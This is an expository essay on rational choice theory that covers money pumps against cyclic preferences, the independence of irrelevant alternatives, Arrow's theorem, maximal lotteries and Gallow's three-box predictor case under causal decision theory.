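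A first pick is safe from this pump only if the agent prefers none of the other options to it. The pump therefore works on a forward-looking agent when, for every option on the menu, the agent prefers some other option. The man who prefers steak to chicken, but orders chicken when there is also fish, can avoid the pump. If he ordered chicken and the waiter then withdrew the fish and offered him steak for an extra dollar, he would pay. But he can foresee this and order steak at the start, because no later swap would tempt him away from it. He violates IIA just as Mr. S. does, but unlike Mr. S., he has a safe first pick.

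*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pump with the same structure, the Three-Way Money Pump, but denies that it is a form of exploitation. An agent that starts with A might end up with C−, which it prefers to A. It has not paid for something it already had, and the exploiter had to give up C to get the money. Gustafsson argues that it is not enough that the agent ends up with C− when it could have had C, because this standard would condemn agents whose preferences are clearly rational.

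His example is an endless series of offers of ever larger sums of money. The agent can stop at any point and keep the latest sum, but if it accepts every offer, it has to return the money and pay a little extra. Wherever it stops, it would have had more if it had stopped one offer later. Any agent that prefers more money to less must therefore pass up a guaranteed gain.

This worry seems manageable, because Mr. S. faces only two choices. In a finite sequence without chance events, an agent that ranks all the outcomes in a single order can look ahead and get the best one. That agent would pass a standard limited to finite sequences, and Mr. S. would still fail it. Whether the department head profits also depends on how we set up the story. If he has to appoint Mr. S. to one of the posts and doesn't care which, he gains $25 and gives up nothing.

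Gustafsson's own pump meets the stricter standard. Suppose the department will draw lots to assign Mr. S. to A, B or C, each with a one-in-three chance. Before the draw, the department head offers to let the result stand if Mr. S. pays $25. If he refuses, then after the draw he can pay $50 to swap A for C, B for A or C for B, depending on what he drew.

Assume that $50 is also small enough that Mr. S. would pay it to swap whatever he drew. If he refuses to pay before the draw, he has a one-in-three chance of each post but always loses $50. Paying $25 at the start gives him the same chances for less money, so he pays. Yet he began with those chances and could have kept them for free by refusing both offers.

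In this version, Mr. S. never chooses from {A, B, C}, so it makes no difference how sensibly he would choose from it. Gustafsson designed the pump for agents that follow Ahmed's rule of self-regulation, which is to avoid outcomes they would not choose from the full list. The lottery without a payment is better than either outcome Mr. S. can expect, so he would choose neither from the full list. He can't avoid both, so the rule doesn't help him.

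### What the withdrawal still assumes

The withdrawal pump needs no premise about how pairwise preferences govern choices from larger menus, but it relies on two other substantial assumptions. One is separability, which means that once Mr. S. has picked A and the department head has withdrawn B, Mr. S.'s next choice must depend only on the options he can still get. An agent that always kept its first pick would escape the pump, but it would violate separability because its later choices would depend on that pick.

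The other assumption is that the withdrawn option does not affect the agent's pairwise preferences. It requires Mr. S. to choose between A and C− as he would if nobody had ever offered him B. An agent can satisfy separability and still violate this assumption. The offer of B may have changed what it means to take A, or what the agent believes about C, and that change can remain after B is withdrawn.

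Some assumptions of this kind seem unavoidable. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They show that an agent's behaviour can meet both while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive consistency, they have to combine maximal opportunism with two further conditions. Together, these imply that one ordering of the options accounts for the agent's choices, and that the choices satisfy the sure-thing principle. Roughly, under this principle, an event in which two options give the same result should make no difference to the choice between them.

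Their result concerns behaviour, and an imagined agent can illustrate part of it. The agent takes A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. Offered all three, it picks at random and then refuses every swap. Its choices from pairs form a cycle, but the department head can't collect anything from it by withdrawing an option. To conclude that this agent is irrational, we have to defend separability, because the agent has lost no money.

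### When the withdrawn option matters

Maurice's case shows how an option can still matter after it is withdrawn. Suppose he picks Rome from the full menu. His travel agent then cancels the mountaineering trip and offers to let him stay at home for a small fee. Given only Rome and home, Maurice would choose home. But he has just turned down the mountains, and he might feel that staying at home would still be cowardly. If so, he keeps his ticket to Rome and pays nothing. If he feels that staying at home is no longer cowardly once the trip is cancelled, the money pump works on him, and he pays for something he could have had for free.

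Amartya Sen gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. Her choices violate IIA without forming a cycle. If another guest takes the second apple after she has taken hers, she won't pay to put hers back, because her rule is to leave something for others when she chooses, and she did. An observer who knew only that she prefers nothing to a lone apple would wrongly predict that she would pay.

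The other options can also carry information. Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996), in *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences*, adapt the frog's legs story into a cycle. A woman visits three unfamiliar restaurants on three evenings:

| Evening | Menu | Her choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Salmon, steak | Salmon |
| 2 | Salmon, frog's legs | Frog's legs |
| 3 | Steak, frog's legs | Steak |

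A diner offered two dishes at a time chooses salmon over steak, steak over frog's legs, and frog's legs over salmon. Yet her ranking is consistent: good steak, then frog's legs, then salmon, then bad steak. She sees frog's legs on the menu as a sign that the kitchen is good, and without that sign she doesn't trust the steak.

If a pairwise preference is what an agent would choose from a pair, her pairwise preferences are cyclic. But the withdrawal pump wouldn't work on her. Offered all three dishes, she would order steak. If the waiter then said the frog's legs had run out and offered her salmon for an extra dollar, she would keep the steak, because she would still believe the kitchen was good.

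Kirchsteiger and Puppe prove that even slight information of this kind can produce cycles. In their model, three options vary in quality, and each combination of qualities gives the agent one of the six possible rankings. The agent assigns probabilities to these rankings, which may change with the pair on offer. A rule that turns these probabilities into a choice must always give a single answer, and must pick X over Y when the agent is certain that X is better. For every such rule, some beliefs lead to cyclic choices, and these beliefs can differ from pair to pair by as little as we like.

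This can happen, for example, if the agent acts on whichever ranking it considers most likely. Suppose it considers two rankings almost equally likely, A over B over C and B over C over A, and the others much less likely. Seeing the menu {A, B} makes the first ranking seem slightly more likely, so it takes A. Seeing {A, C} makes the second seem slightly more likely, so it takes C. Both rankings put B above C, so it takes B from {B, C}. Its choices form a cycle, though it always acts on an orderly ranking and its beliefs hardly change between menus. If its beliefs were exactly the same for every menu, this rule would never produce a cycle.

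A further theorem shows that the beliefs that produce cycles fill a region of positive size, however close together the beliefs for different menus are required to be. It assumes that the agent picks an option when almost certain that it is better, and never stops picking it as it becomes more likely to be better. The theorem doesn't establish how large the region is, so such cycles could still be uncommon.

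In competitive situations, an option's worth can depend directly on which option the agent rejects. *Money-Pump Arguments* mentions special dice that produce cycles when a person prefers whichever die is more likely to win. One such set has these numbers, each appearing on two faces:

| Die | Numbers | Beats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B, with probability 5/9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C, with probability 5/9 |
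| C | 3, 5, 7 | A, with probability 5/9 |

Suppose a player chooses one of two dice, her opponent rolls the other, and the higher number wins. She should take A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. These choices form a cycle, but each gives her the better chance of winning.

Suppose someone tries the withdrawal pump on her. She picks A from the three dice, he removes B, and her opponent is left with C, so she has a 4/9 chance of winning. For a small fee, she can swap dice with her opponent and raise her chance to 5/9. She pays. We have to mention both dice to describe what she bought, which is C against A. She couldn't have had that for free by picking C at the start, because he would then have removed A and left her opponent with B, which beats C.

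### Redescribing the options

These cases suggest a general way to remove cycles by including the relevant part of the menu in each option's description. For the woman in the restaurants, we can replace "steak" with "good steak" and "steak of doubtful quality", and her choices then fit a single ranking. For Maurice, we can divide "staying at home" into two options according to the alternative. He then ranks staying at home when he could visit Rome first, followed by visiting Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home when he could go mountaineering.

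If we always allowed this, no agent could have cyclic preferences, because "C when the alternative is A" and "C when the alternative is B" would always be different options, and we could never link the agent's choices from different pairs into a circle. Levy, following Broome, concludes that acyclicity would then be an empty requirement. Kirchsteiger and Puppe cite the economist Paul Anand's result that any intransitive behaviour can be described as transitive, and vice versa. Anand therefore called transitivity "a matter of language, not of behaviour".

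Redescription also comes too late to help an outside observer. Kirchsteiger and Puppe point out that an experimenter has to list the options before seeing what anyone chooses. If the steaks in two restaurants were physically identical and the woman was simply wrong about their quality, the experimenter could hardly know in advance that they should count as different options for her. Choosing a description afterwards because it makes her choices transitive would assume what the experiment was meant to test.

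The requirement becomes empty unless we limit which differences count. Gustafsson again counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. Maurice can reasonably care about being a coward but, in Gustafsson's view, not about the mere fact that one unchosen trip was on the list and another was not. The option to compare is therefore "staying at home without being a coward".

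This also answers a technical difficulty. A pump seems unable to test Maurice's preference between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome", because offering him both would make mountaineering an alternative. But someone could offer him a choice between mountaineering and a stay at home that involved no cowardice. If he preferred that stay to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to that stay, he would have a genuine cycle, and *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that the usual pump would work on him.

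Levy grants that some differences don't count. Suppose taking C from {A, C} differs from taking it from {B, C} only in which option the agent leaves behind, and that the agent must treat the two as the same. Levy maintains that the agent may still regard C differently when both A and B are available, so it could happily take A from the full menu even though it prefers C when A and C are the only options. This is a fair reply to the argument from a single choice, which requires the agent's preference for C over A to carry over to the full menu.

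This reply is weaker against the withdrawal pump. However the agent regarded C when all three options were available, it faces a choice between A and C again once it has picked A and B has been withdrawn. To refuse the swap without violating separability, it would have to say that B's earlier presence still makes A or C a different option. Maurice, the woman in the restaurant and the dice player can each explain why another option makes such a difference. But Mr. S. cares only about rank and salary, and the remaining posts keep the same rank and salary when the department head withdraws the associate professorship.

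## How can an agent choose from a menu that contains a cycle?

Mr. S. still has to sign one of the three contracts, and for each of them he prefers another. Most of the rules for choosing in his position come from the theory of voting, because a committee that decides by majority can have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Three voters rank three options:

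- Voter 1: A, then B, then C
- Voter 2: B, then C, then A
- Voter 3: C, then A, then B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, which completes the cycle.

### Where cycles come from

The three rankings can also belong to one person who judges options by three criteria, as Thoma did with the flats. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, describes an experiment from 1954 in which Kenneth May asked 62 college students to compare three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. May's descriptions of the partners ranked them as follows:

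| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Looks | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

Seventeen students gave cyclic answers, and all of them preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. This pattern results from choosing whichever partner is better on two of the three criteria. Random answers would have produced about as many cycles, but roughly half would have run in the other direction.

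Mr. S. has only two criteria, rank and salary. His preferences form a cycle because the criterion that prevails depends on how large the differences are. The psychologist Amos Tversky found the same pattern in 1969 with lotteries. Some people preferred a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 8/24 chance of $4.75, that lottery to a 9/24 chance of $4.50, and so on down to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. But they preferred the last lottery to the first. They seem to have chosen the larger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when the chances were far apart.

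Some sets of rankings never produce a majority cycle. Suppose three bears are sharing a pot of porridge. Papa Bear wants it as hot as possible, Mama Bear wants it as cold as possible, and Baby Bear wants it warm, with hot as his second choice. The options lie on a line from cold to hot, and each bear likes them less the further they are from his or her favourite in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have rankings like these, the majority ranking never contains a cycle. The middle option on such a line is never anyone's last choice, so Condorcet's options can't be lined up in this way, because each of them is somebody's last choice.

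### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method of combining rankings would do better than majority comparison. He considered a finite group of voters and at least three options, and laid down five conditions:

1. The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. The group's preferences always form a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
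3. If every voter strictly prefers X to Y, so does the group.
4. No voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.
5. The group's preference between X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all five.

The fifth condition is also called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from the principle of that name in the restaurant story. The restaurant principle concerns one agent's choices from different menus. Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and concerns what happens when the voters' rankings change. Arrow may have confused the two. He defended his condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the poll, but the death removes an option from the menu without changing anybody's ranking.

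Arrow's independence condition turns Condorcet's example into a general problem. Suppose three voters use a method that treats all voters alike and all options alike. Under the condition, the method's ranking of any two options can depend only on how the voters split on that pair, so it must settle every two-to-one split the same way. Condorcet's example then gives a cycle if the majority always wins, and the same cycle in reverse if the minority always wins.

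If the method instead declared a tie whenever the voters split two to one, it would not always produce a ranking. Suppose two voters rank A first, then B, then C, and the third ranks B first, then C, then A. A ties with B and with C, so any ranking would have to tie B with C as well, even though all three voters prefer B to C.

A method can satisfy the other four conditions if its ranking of two options also depends on how voters rank the other options. Under the Borda count, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. In Condorcet's example, every option gets three points, so A and C tie. If the voters' rankings change to B-A-C, C-A-B and B-C-A, each voter still ranks A against C as before, but C gets three points and A gets two. The group now prefers C to A only because the voters have changed their opinions of B.

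Weakening the second condition, so that only the group's strict preferences have to be transitive, helps less. Some methods then satisfy the other four conditions, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that all these methods give power to a fixed set of voters. The group strictly prefers one option to another when everyone in this set does, and each member can veto a strict preference that goes against their own.

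### One agent with several priorities

Arrow's theorem also applies to a single agent if we replace the voters with criteria that only rank the options. An agent that can measure all its criteria on a common scale can avoid cycles by adding up each option's scores and ranking the options by their totals. Arrow saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Adding up scores for one person's own criteria seems less strange, but people don't always know how to weigh one priority against another.

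Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person with several priorities about how an automated system should make decisions. Each priority has its own ranking and a weight. When the person compares two outcomes, the model adds up the weighted evidence for each outcome separately, which allows it to distinguish three cases:

- If there is little evidence on either side, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich.
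- If there is a lot of evidence and the two sides are close, the person is conflicted, as when the trolley will hit either her mother or 1,000 strangers.
- Otherwise, she prefers the outcome with more evidence for it.

Researchers who collect such comparisons often require people to choose one option. Flanigan and Si simulated people who, when indifferent or conflicted, tossed a coin, followed their most heavily weighted priority or favoured the option most like themselves. A learning program that treated these choices as ordinary answers misjudged the weights by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Its recommended decisions lost at most 2.6 per cent of the available value on average, but 17 to 39 per cent in the worst case.

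Forced answers can also create cycles. If someone is conflicted about all three pairs and tosses a coin for each, there are eight equally likely sets of answers, and two are cycles. One time in four, she will seem to have cyclic preferences when she has preferential gaps. May's students also couldn't decline to choose, though coin tosses would not explain why all 17 cycles ran the same way.

Other answers may look inconsistent because the question leaves something out. For example, if a person wants the system to spread harm fairly between groups, her choice of whom to spare in one accident will depend on whom the system spares in others, and a question about a single accident doesn't mention those.

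It therefore seems sensible to let people report indecision before concluding that their preferences are cyclic. Letting them report it can also make their priorities easier to learn. In one set of simulations, the error in the weights, which can be at most 2, was 0.014 after 100 questions when people could report indecision and 0.16 when they had to choose.

### Rules that pick from the cycle

Suppose the cycle is genuine, and a committee of nine has to choose from {A, B, C}. Its members rank the options as follows:

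| Members | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A beats B by seven votes to two, B beats C by six to three, and C beats A by five to four. The margins are 5, 3 and 1. A single agent would get the same margins from three priorities with weights of 4, 3 and 2 if it compared each pair by adding up the weights on either side. Four rules give four different results:

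| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Treat the whole cycle as tied | A, B or C |
| Drop the weakest comparison | A |
| Strike out the option with the heaviest defeat, then repeat | C |
| Randomise so that no other lottery is preferred | A with probability 3/9, B with 1/9, C with 5/9 |

Because the preferences form a cycle, any rule that picks A, B or C outright violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but the rules differ in which other properties they preserve.

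The committee could treat the whole cycle as tied by choosing from the top cycle, which is the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. This rule satisfies a condition called expansion, under which an option that may be chosen from each of two menus may also be chosen from the two combined. But the rule does not take into account the size of each majority, so the committee may choose B even though seven of its nine members prefer A.

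The top-cycle rule also permits a bad choice among Mr. S.'s four contracts. He prefers A to A−, A− to B, B to C and C to A, so all four are in the top cycle. The rule would allow him to choose A−, the full professorship minus $25, even though A, the full professorship itself, is also available.

In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok (2018) propose a version that avoids this. They separate the comparisons an agent is sure about, which are transitive but may leave some pairs unranked, from its choices between pairs, which may form a cycle. The agent first discards every option that another one surely beats, then takes the top cycle of what is left. Mr. S. is sure that a post is worse if he has to pay $25, so he discards A− and treats the other three as tied. The agent still chooses an option that beats all the others if there is one, and removing options it would have rejected never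 makes another rejected option acceptable.

If the committee drops the weakest comparison, which is C's one-vote win over A, then A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, so it chooses A. This rule also selects an option that beats all the others whenever one exists, and it gives the committee a complete ranking. But it violates Arrow's independence condition as well as IIA. If all nine members moved B to the bottom of their rankings, C would beat both A and B and win, although nobody would have changed their mind about A and C.

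The rule also requires a meaningful measure of how strongly one option is preferred to another. A committee can count votes, and Mr. S. could perhaps use the most he would pay for each swap. An agent that has only pairwise preferences can't use the rule, because nothing makes one of its comparisons weaker than the others.

Eliminating options in rounds uses the same margins but produces a different winner. B loses by the largest margin, so the committee removes it, and C then beats A by five votes to four. An option that beats all the others survives every round because it never loses. The committee violates IIA because it chooses C from the full menu but would choose B if A were unavailable.

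### Choosing in rounds and setting the order

Many committees use a simpler kind of elimination, in which they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. This doesn't require margins, but somebody has to decide the order:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

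As with Sophie's majors, the option left out of the first comparison always wins, so a chair who wants C only has to start with A against B. This also works on one person, so an estate agent who wanted Thoma to take the largest flat could first ask her to choose between the other two.

Members who know one another's rankings can look ahead. If the first vote is between A and B, they can see that A would then lose to C, while B would beat C. They are therefore choosing between C and B, and the majority votes for B. By the same reasoning, C wins in the second row and A in the third. The chair can still obtain any of the three results but has to choose a different order.

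In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow defended transitivity on the ground that a group's choice should not depend on the path it takes. The economist Charles Plott turned this idea into a precise condition in 1973. Suppose an agent divides a menu into smaller ones, chooses from each, and then chooses again from the options it has selected. Its choices satisfy path independence if the result is the same however it divides the menu. If c(S) stands for the options it chooses from menu S, the condition is

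c(S ∪ T) = c(c(S) ∪ c(T)).

If an agent follows its cyclic preferences when it chooses from pairs, no rule for choosing from the full menu {A, B, C} can make its choices path-independent. When the agent splits the menu in two, chooses from each part and then chooses between the results, the outcome depends on the split. Splitting the menu into {A, B} and {C} leads to C, {B, C} and {A} to A, and {A, C} and {B} to B. The choice from the full menu can't equal all three. Treating the options as tied or using a lottery doesn't help.

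Plott showed that transitive strict preferences are enough for path independence, even without full transitivity. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste meets this condition, so she ends up willing to take either B or C however someone divides her menu.

### Choosing a lottery

Fishburn points out that an agent with cyclic preferences over A, B and C can also consider lotteries over the three. To compare lotteries, Fishburn uses skew-symmetric bilinear utility. Ordinary utility gives each option a number. This theory gives a number φ(X, Y) to each pair, which represents how strongly the agent prefers X to Y. Reversing the pair changes the sign, so φ(Y, X) = −φ(X, Y). For lotteries p and q,

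φ(p, q) = Σ p(X) q(Y) φ(X, Y),

where the sum covers every way of drawing one option from each lottery. The agent prefers p to q when the total is positive.

For the committee, we can set φ to the margins, so that φ(A, B) = 5, φ(B, C) = 3 and φ(C, A) = 1. Suppose we then draw an option from each lottery and pick a committee member at random. As Brandl and Brandt (2017) explain in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, the committee prefers p to q if that member is more likely to prefer the option from p than the option from q.

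A maximal lottery is one to which the agent prefers no other lottery. At least one always exists, as Germain Kreweras first showed in 1961. To find the committee's, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The lottery's scores against the three options are:

- against A: c − 5b
- against B: 5a − 3c
- against C: 3b − a

No option's score can be negative, or the committee would prefer that option to the lottery. The scores, weighted by a, b and c, add up to φ(p, p), which is zero. Since each option has some chance of winning here, all three scores must be zero. This gives c = 5b and a = 3b, so the probabilities are 3/9, 1/9 and 5/9. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If the margins were equal, each option would have a one-in-three chance. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that there is only one maximal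 lottery when an odd number of voters have strict preferences.

Brandl and Brandt prove that choosing maximal lotteries satisfies both IIA and expansion, provided that the menu contains every lottery over the available options. This is possible because removing an option also removes every lottery that might produce it. If B becomes unavailable, so does the committee's lottery, and the committee chooses C for certain. But IIA still fails for the final outcomes, because the committee gets A a third of the time from the full menu and never from {A, C}.

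They also show how this avoids Arrow's result. They assume that each voter prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the option they rank higher. Adding up these preferences is then the only method that treats all voters alike, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies Arrow's independence condition. In return, they give up the requirement that the group's preferences be transitive.

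Two further conditions support maximal lotteries. The first is that if two committees separately choose the same lottery, they should still choose it after they merge. The second is that nobody should be able to manipulate the result by adding near-copies of existing options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that any method that treats all options alike and satisfies formal versions of these two conditions must select exactly the maximal lotteries.

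### Trading after the draw

Brandl and Brandt see this as an answer to the money pump. In their view, the pump works by splitting the menu into pairs and leaving out the mixtures. An agent that could choose from all the mixtures would take its favourite and have no reason to exchange it later.

This is right until the draw. Suppose Mr. S. has the same margins as the committee and holds its lottery. He doesn't prefer A, B, C or any mixture of them to the lottery, so he won't pay to swap. But after the draw he holds a single post, and if $25 is a small enough price, he will pay for the same swaps as when the department drew lots: A for C, B for A or C for B.

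The swaps give him a 1/9 chance of A, a 5/9 chance of B and a 3/9 chance of C. By his preferences before the draw, this is neither better nor worse than the lottery he started with, since that lottery scores zero against every mixture of the three, so he has paid $25 for nothing. Randomising protects him only if the draw is final or he can keep to its result by turning down a post he strictly prefers. Picking a post outright would be no safer, because the department head could still withdraw one of the others and offer him a swap.

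A group can adopt some mixtures directly, without drawing one option at random. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates who have to divide a nation's budget between education, transport, health and the military. The delegates consider four proposals, and majority preferences over three of them form a cycle, with margins of 40, 10 and 10. The best mixture gives these three proposals weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the delegates can adopt it as a budget, with 25 per cent for education, 26.7 for transport, 30 for health and 18.3 for the military. They then have the mixture itself rather than a single proposal, and they don't collectively prefer any other mixture to it. The example assumes that spending on a department has no diminishing returns and doesn't affect the value of spending on another.

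If Mr. S. tried to copy the delegates by dividing each year among the posts, he would still hold only one post at a time. If he had the same preferences about each part of the year, he would always be willing to pay to swap his current post for another.

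## When is a smaller choice part of a larger one?

If Mr. S. signs the contract for A, he violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) only if the choice between A and C is part of the choice among all three posts. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow examines when one choice is part of another in this sense. The agent in Gallow's example wants only money, and her preferences form a cycle because she follows causal decision theory, one of the two leading theories of rational choice.

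Under causal decision theory, an agent should take the option it expects to have the best effects. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory, the agent should take the option it would be happiest to learn it had taken. Gallow illustrates the difference with a player who may take one of two boxes, L and M. If a predictor expected her to take L, there is $100 in L and $110 in M. If it expected her to take M, L is empty and M holds $10. The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, so players who take L get $90 on average and those who take M get $20. Evidential theory therefore recommends L. But the predictor has already filled the boxes, and M always holds $10 more than L, so causal theory recommends M. Gallow agrees with causal theory here, and imagines that the player will give her winnings to an orphan, Oliver, who can see into both boxes and begs her to take M whatever he sees.

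### Three boxes and a predictor

In the main example, the player may take one of three boxes. The predictor has filled them according to which one it expected her to take:

| Expected choice | In A | In B | In C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | nothing | $100 | a bill for $100 |
| B | a bill for $100 | nothing | $100 |
| C | $100 | a bill for $100 | nothing |

Whichever box she takes, there is an 80 per cent chance that the predictor expected it and a 10 per cent chance that it expected each of the others.

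Let a, b and c be her probabilities of taking boxes A, B and C. The probability that the predictor expected B is then 0.1a + 0.8b + 0.1c, and the probability that it expected C is 0.1a + 0.1b + 0.8c. Box A costs her $100 if the predictor expected B and earns her $100 if it expected C, so its expected value is U(A) = 100(0.1a + 0.1b + 0.8c) − 100(0.1a + 0.8b + 0.1c) = 70(c − b). By the same calculation, U(B) = 70(a − c) and U(C) = 70(b − a).

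The best box depends on which one she expects to take. If she is sure she will take A, then B is best. If she is sure she will take B, then C is best, and if she is sure she will take C, then A is best.

Now suppose someone takes C off the menu. The predictor may still have wrongly expected C, but the player knows she won't take it, so c = 0 and b = 1 − a. Then U(A) = 70a − 70 and U(B) = 70a, so B is worth $70 more than A whatever she thinks she will do. Likewise, C is worth $70 more than B when A is unavailable, and A is worth $70 more than C when B is. Her pairwise preferences are therefore B ≻ A, C ≻ B and A ≻ C, a cycle that runs in the opposite direction to Mr. S.'s.

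Gallow needs only a small part of causal decision theory, called Minimal CDT, to get this cycle. Under Minimal CDT, if one of two options has the higher expected value whichever of them the agent chooses, the agent must choose that option. Causal theorists who disagree about harder cases accept this principle.

The player has to take one of the three boxes, and each would be impermissible if she were choosing only between it and a certain one of the others. She therefore seems to violate IIA whichever box she takes.

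She also seems to violate normal-form extensive-form equivalence, a principle about choices made in two steps. It implies that if an agent may pass over X when X, Y and Z are all on the menu, it may also turn down X when X is offered first and the choice between Y and Z comes afterwards. The principle applies only if the agent is certain that it will stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected.

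If someone offers the player A first, she knows that after refusing it she would take C over B. She is in effect choosing between A and C, so causal theory requires her to accept A. If someone offers her B first, she knows that after refusing it she would take A over C, so she is in effect choosing between B and A and must accept B. If she may take B from the full menu, she may pass over A, and the principle implies that she may refuse A when it comes first, which causal theory forbids. If she may not take B from the full menu, she must pass over it, and the principle implies that she may refuse B when it comes first, which causal theory also forbids.

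### The assistant who charges $60

Suppose the player has an assistant fetch the box, and the predictor forecasts which box the assistant will finally take. She asks for A. The assistant rules out C and offers to bring B instead for $60. B is worth $70 more to her than A, so she pays. If she had asked for B, the assistant would have offered C for $60, and if she had asked for C, it would have offered A for $60. Even if she knows all this in advance, no first request would keep her from paying. This is the withdrawal pump that the department head used on Mr. S.

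The box she ends up with is empty 80 per cent of the time and otherwise equally likely to hold $100 or a bill for $100. It is worth nothing on average, so she loses an average of $60 each time she plays. She could have had the same box for free by asking for it at the start and refusing to switch.

Causal theorists usually explain why people who take M end up poorer than people who take L by saying that the predictor put less money in front of them. Gallow points out that this explanation doesn't work here, because the three boxes always hold $100, a bill for $100 and nothing, whoever is playing. A player who was indifferent between any two boxes would refuse to pay and would break even on average.

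The player isn't mistaken about what is in the boxes when she pays. If she is the kind of person who switches from A to B, the predictor usually expected B and left a bill to pay in A. Keeping A would cost her $70 on average, while switching costs her only the $60 fee. If she is the kind of person who keeps A, the predictor usually left $100 in B, and she would again do $10 better on average by switching. Switching is the better move for both kinds of player, but players who switch lose $60 on average, while those who keep A lose nothing.

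She would even pay to change the order of the offers. Suppose she will be offered A first unless she pays $60 to be offered B first. She accepts whichever box she is offered first, so she is choosing between A for free and B for $60, and she chooses B.

### Two accounts of a subdecision

A causal theorist could reject IIA or hold that the player faces a dilemma in which every choice is irrational. Gallow prefers to deny that the choice between A and B is a subdecision of the choice among all three boxes.

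Some choices between two options are clearly not part of a choice among three. A guest at her boss's house might choose soda if the boss offers soda or beer, to avoid looking like a drunkard. If the boss also offers whiskey, she might choose beer, to look neither too strait-laced nor too intemperate. She hasn't violated IIA, because the offer of whiskey changes the impression that beer makes and is evidence of how the boss will react to it.

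Gallow describes a decision by its options, the states of the world that the agent can't affect, how strongly the agent desires each option in each state, and the agent's probabilities. To compare a smaller decision with a larger one, we match each option and state in the smaller decision with one in the larger. On what Gallow calls the Simple View, the smaller decision is a subdecision of the larger if we can match them so that

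1. the agent desires each option in each state as strongly as it desires the matching option in the matching state,
2. the agent considers each state, given each option, as probable as the matching state given the matching option.

The guest's choice between soda and beer fails this test because the whiskey changes how much she wants the beer. The player's choice between A and B passes because removing C from the menu changes neither how much she minds being billed $100 nor how reliable the predictor is. On the Simple View, she therefore violates IIA.

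Gallow's own account, No New Cycles, adds a third condition, that no option in the smaller decision belongs to a cycle that includes an added option. These cycles are made up of pairwise rational preferences, which are the preferences it would be rational for the agent to have between two options if no others were available. A cycle may include ties as long as at least one of its preferences is strict. Since C forms a cycle with A and B, the choice between A and B is not a subdecision of the choice among all three.

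The argument for this condition is that C is relevant to how the player compares A and B, because it gives her a new reason to prefer A. If only A and B are available, she has reason to prefer B but none to prefer A. When C is available too, she can also consider that A is better than C and C is better than B, which counts in favour of A but doesn't settle the matter.

### Why the test leaves out some probabilities

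We can also trace the change to the player's beliefs about what she will do. Subtracting the formula for B from the formula for A gives

U(A) − U(B) = 70(3c − 1).

A is therefore worth more than B if she thinks the probability that she will take C is more than one-third. Removing C from the menu reduces that probability to zero, so B is then worth more. We might conclude that a subdecision must also give each option the same probability as the larger decision does.

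Gallow rejects this because it would make IIA trivial. On the menu {A, B}, the probabilities of choosing A and B must add up to one. On {A, B, C}, they add up to less than one if the agent leaves any chance of choosing C. A smaller choice would count as part of a larger one only if the agent was certain that it would choose none of the added options.

A weaker suggestion is that each state should have the same overall probability in both decisions. IIA would then still have some force, but deliberating could change which decision the player faced. As she comes to favour A, it becomes more probable that the predictor expected A. This changes the probabilities of the states, so the decision she faces at the end would not be a subdecision of the one she began with. Since every decision is a subdecision of itself, the two must be different decisions. Gallow finds it hard to see how someone could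 leave a decision merely by thinking about it. If she could, it would be a waste of time to deliberate about her current decision rather than the one she would face at the end.

### The restated principles

Gallow restates IIA so that it applies only to subdecisions. If an agent must not choose an option in a subdecision, it must not choose the matching option in the larger decision. The principle about two-step choices likewise applies only if both steps are subdecisions of the one-step choice.

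Under No New Cycles, neither restated principle has any consequences for the three boxes. Each choice between two boxes leaves out the third, which forms a cycle with those two. The two-step choices are also exempt, because when the player accepts or refuses A at the first step, she is in effect choosing between A and C, and B forms a cycle with them.

Minimal CDT might still conflict with the restated principles in other decisions. To rule this out, Gallow describes a theory that satisfies all of them, set out in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. The theory compares two options by how much better each would look than the other once the agent had chosen it. It then combines these pairwise preferences into one ranking, ignoring a preference only if it would lead to a cycle.

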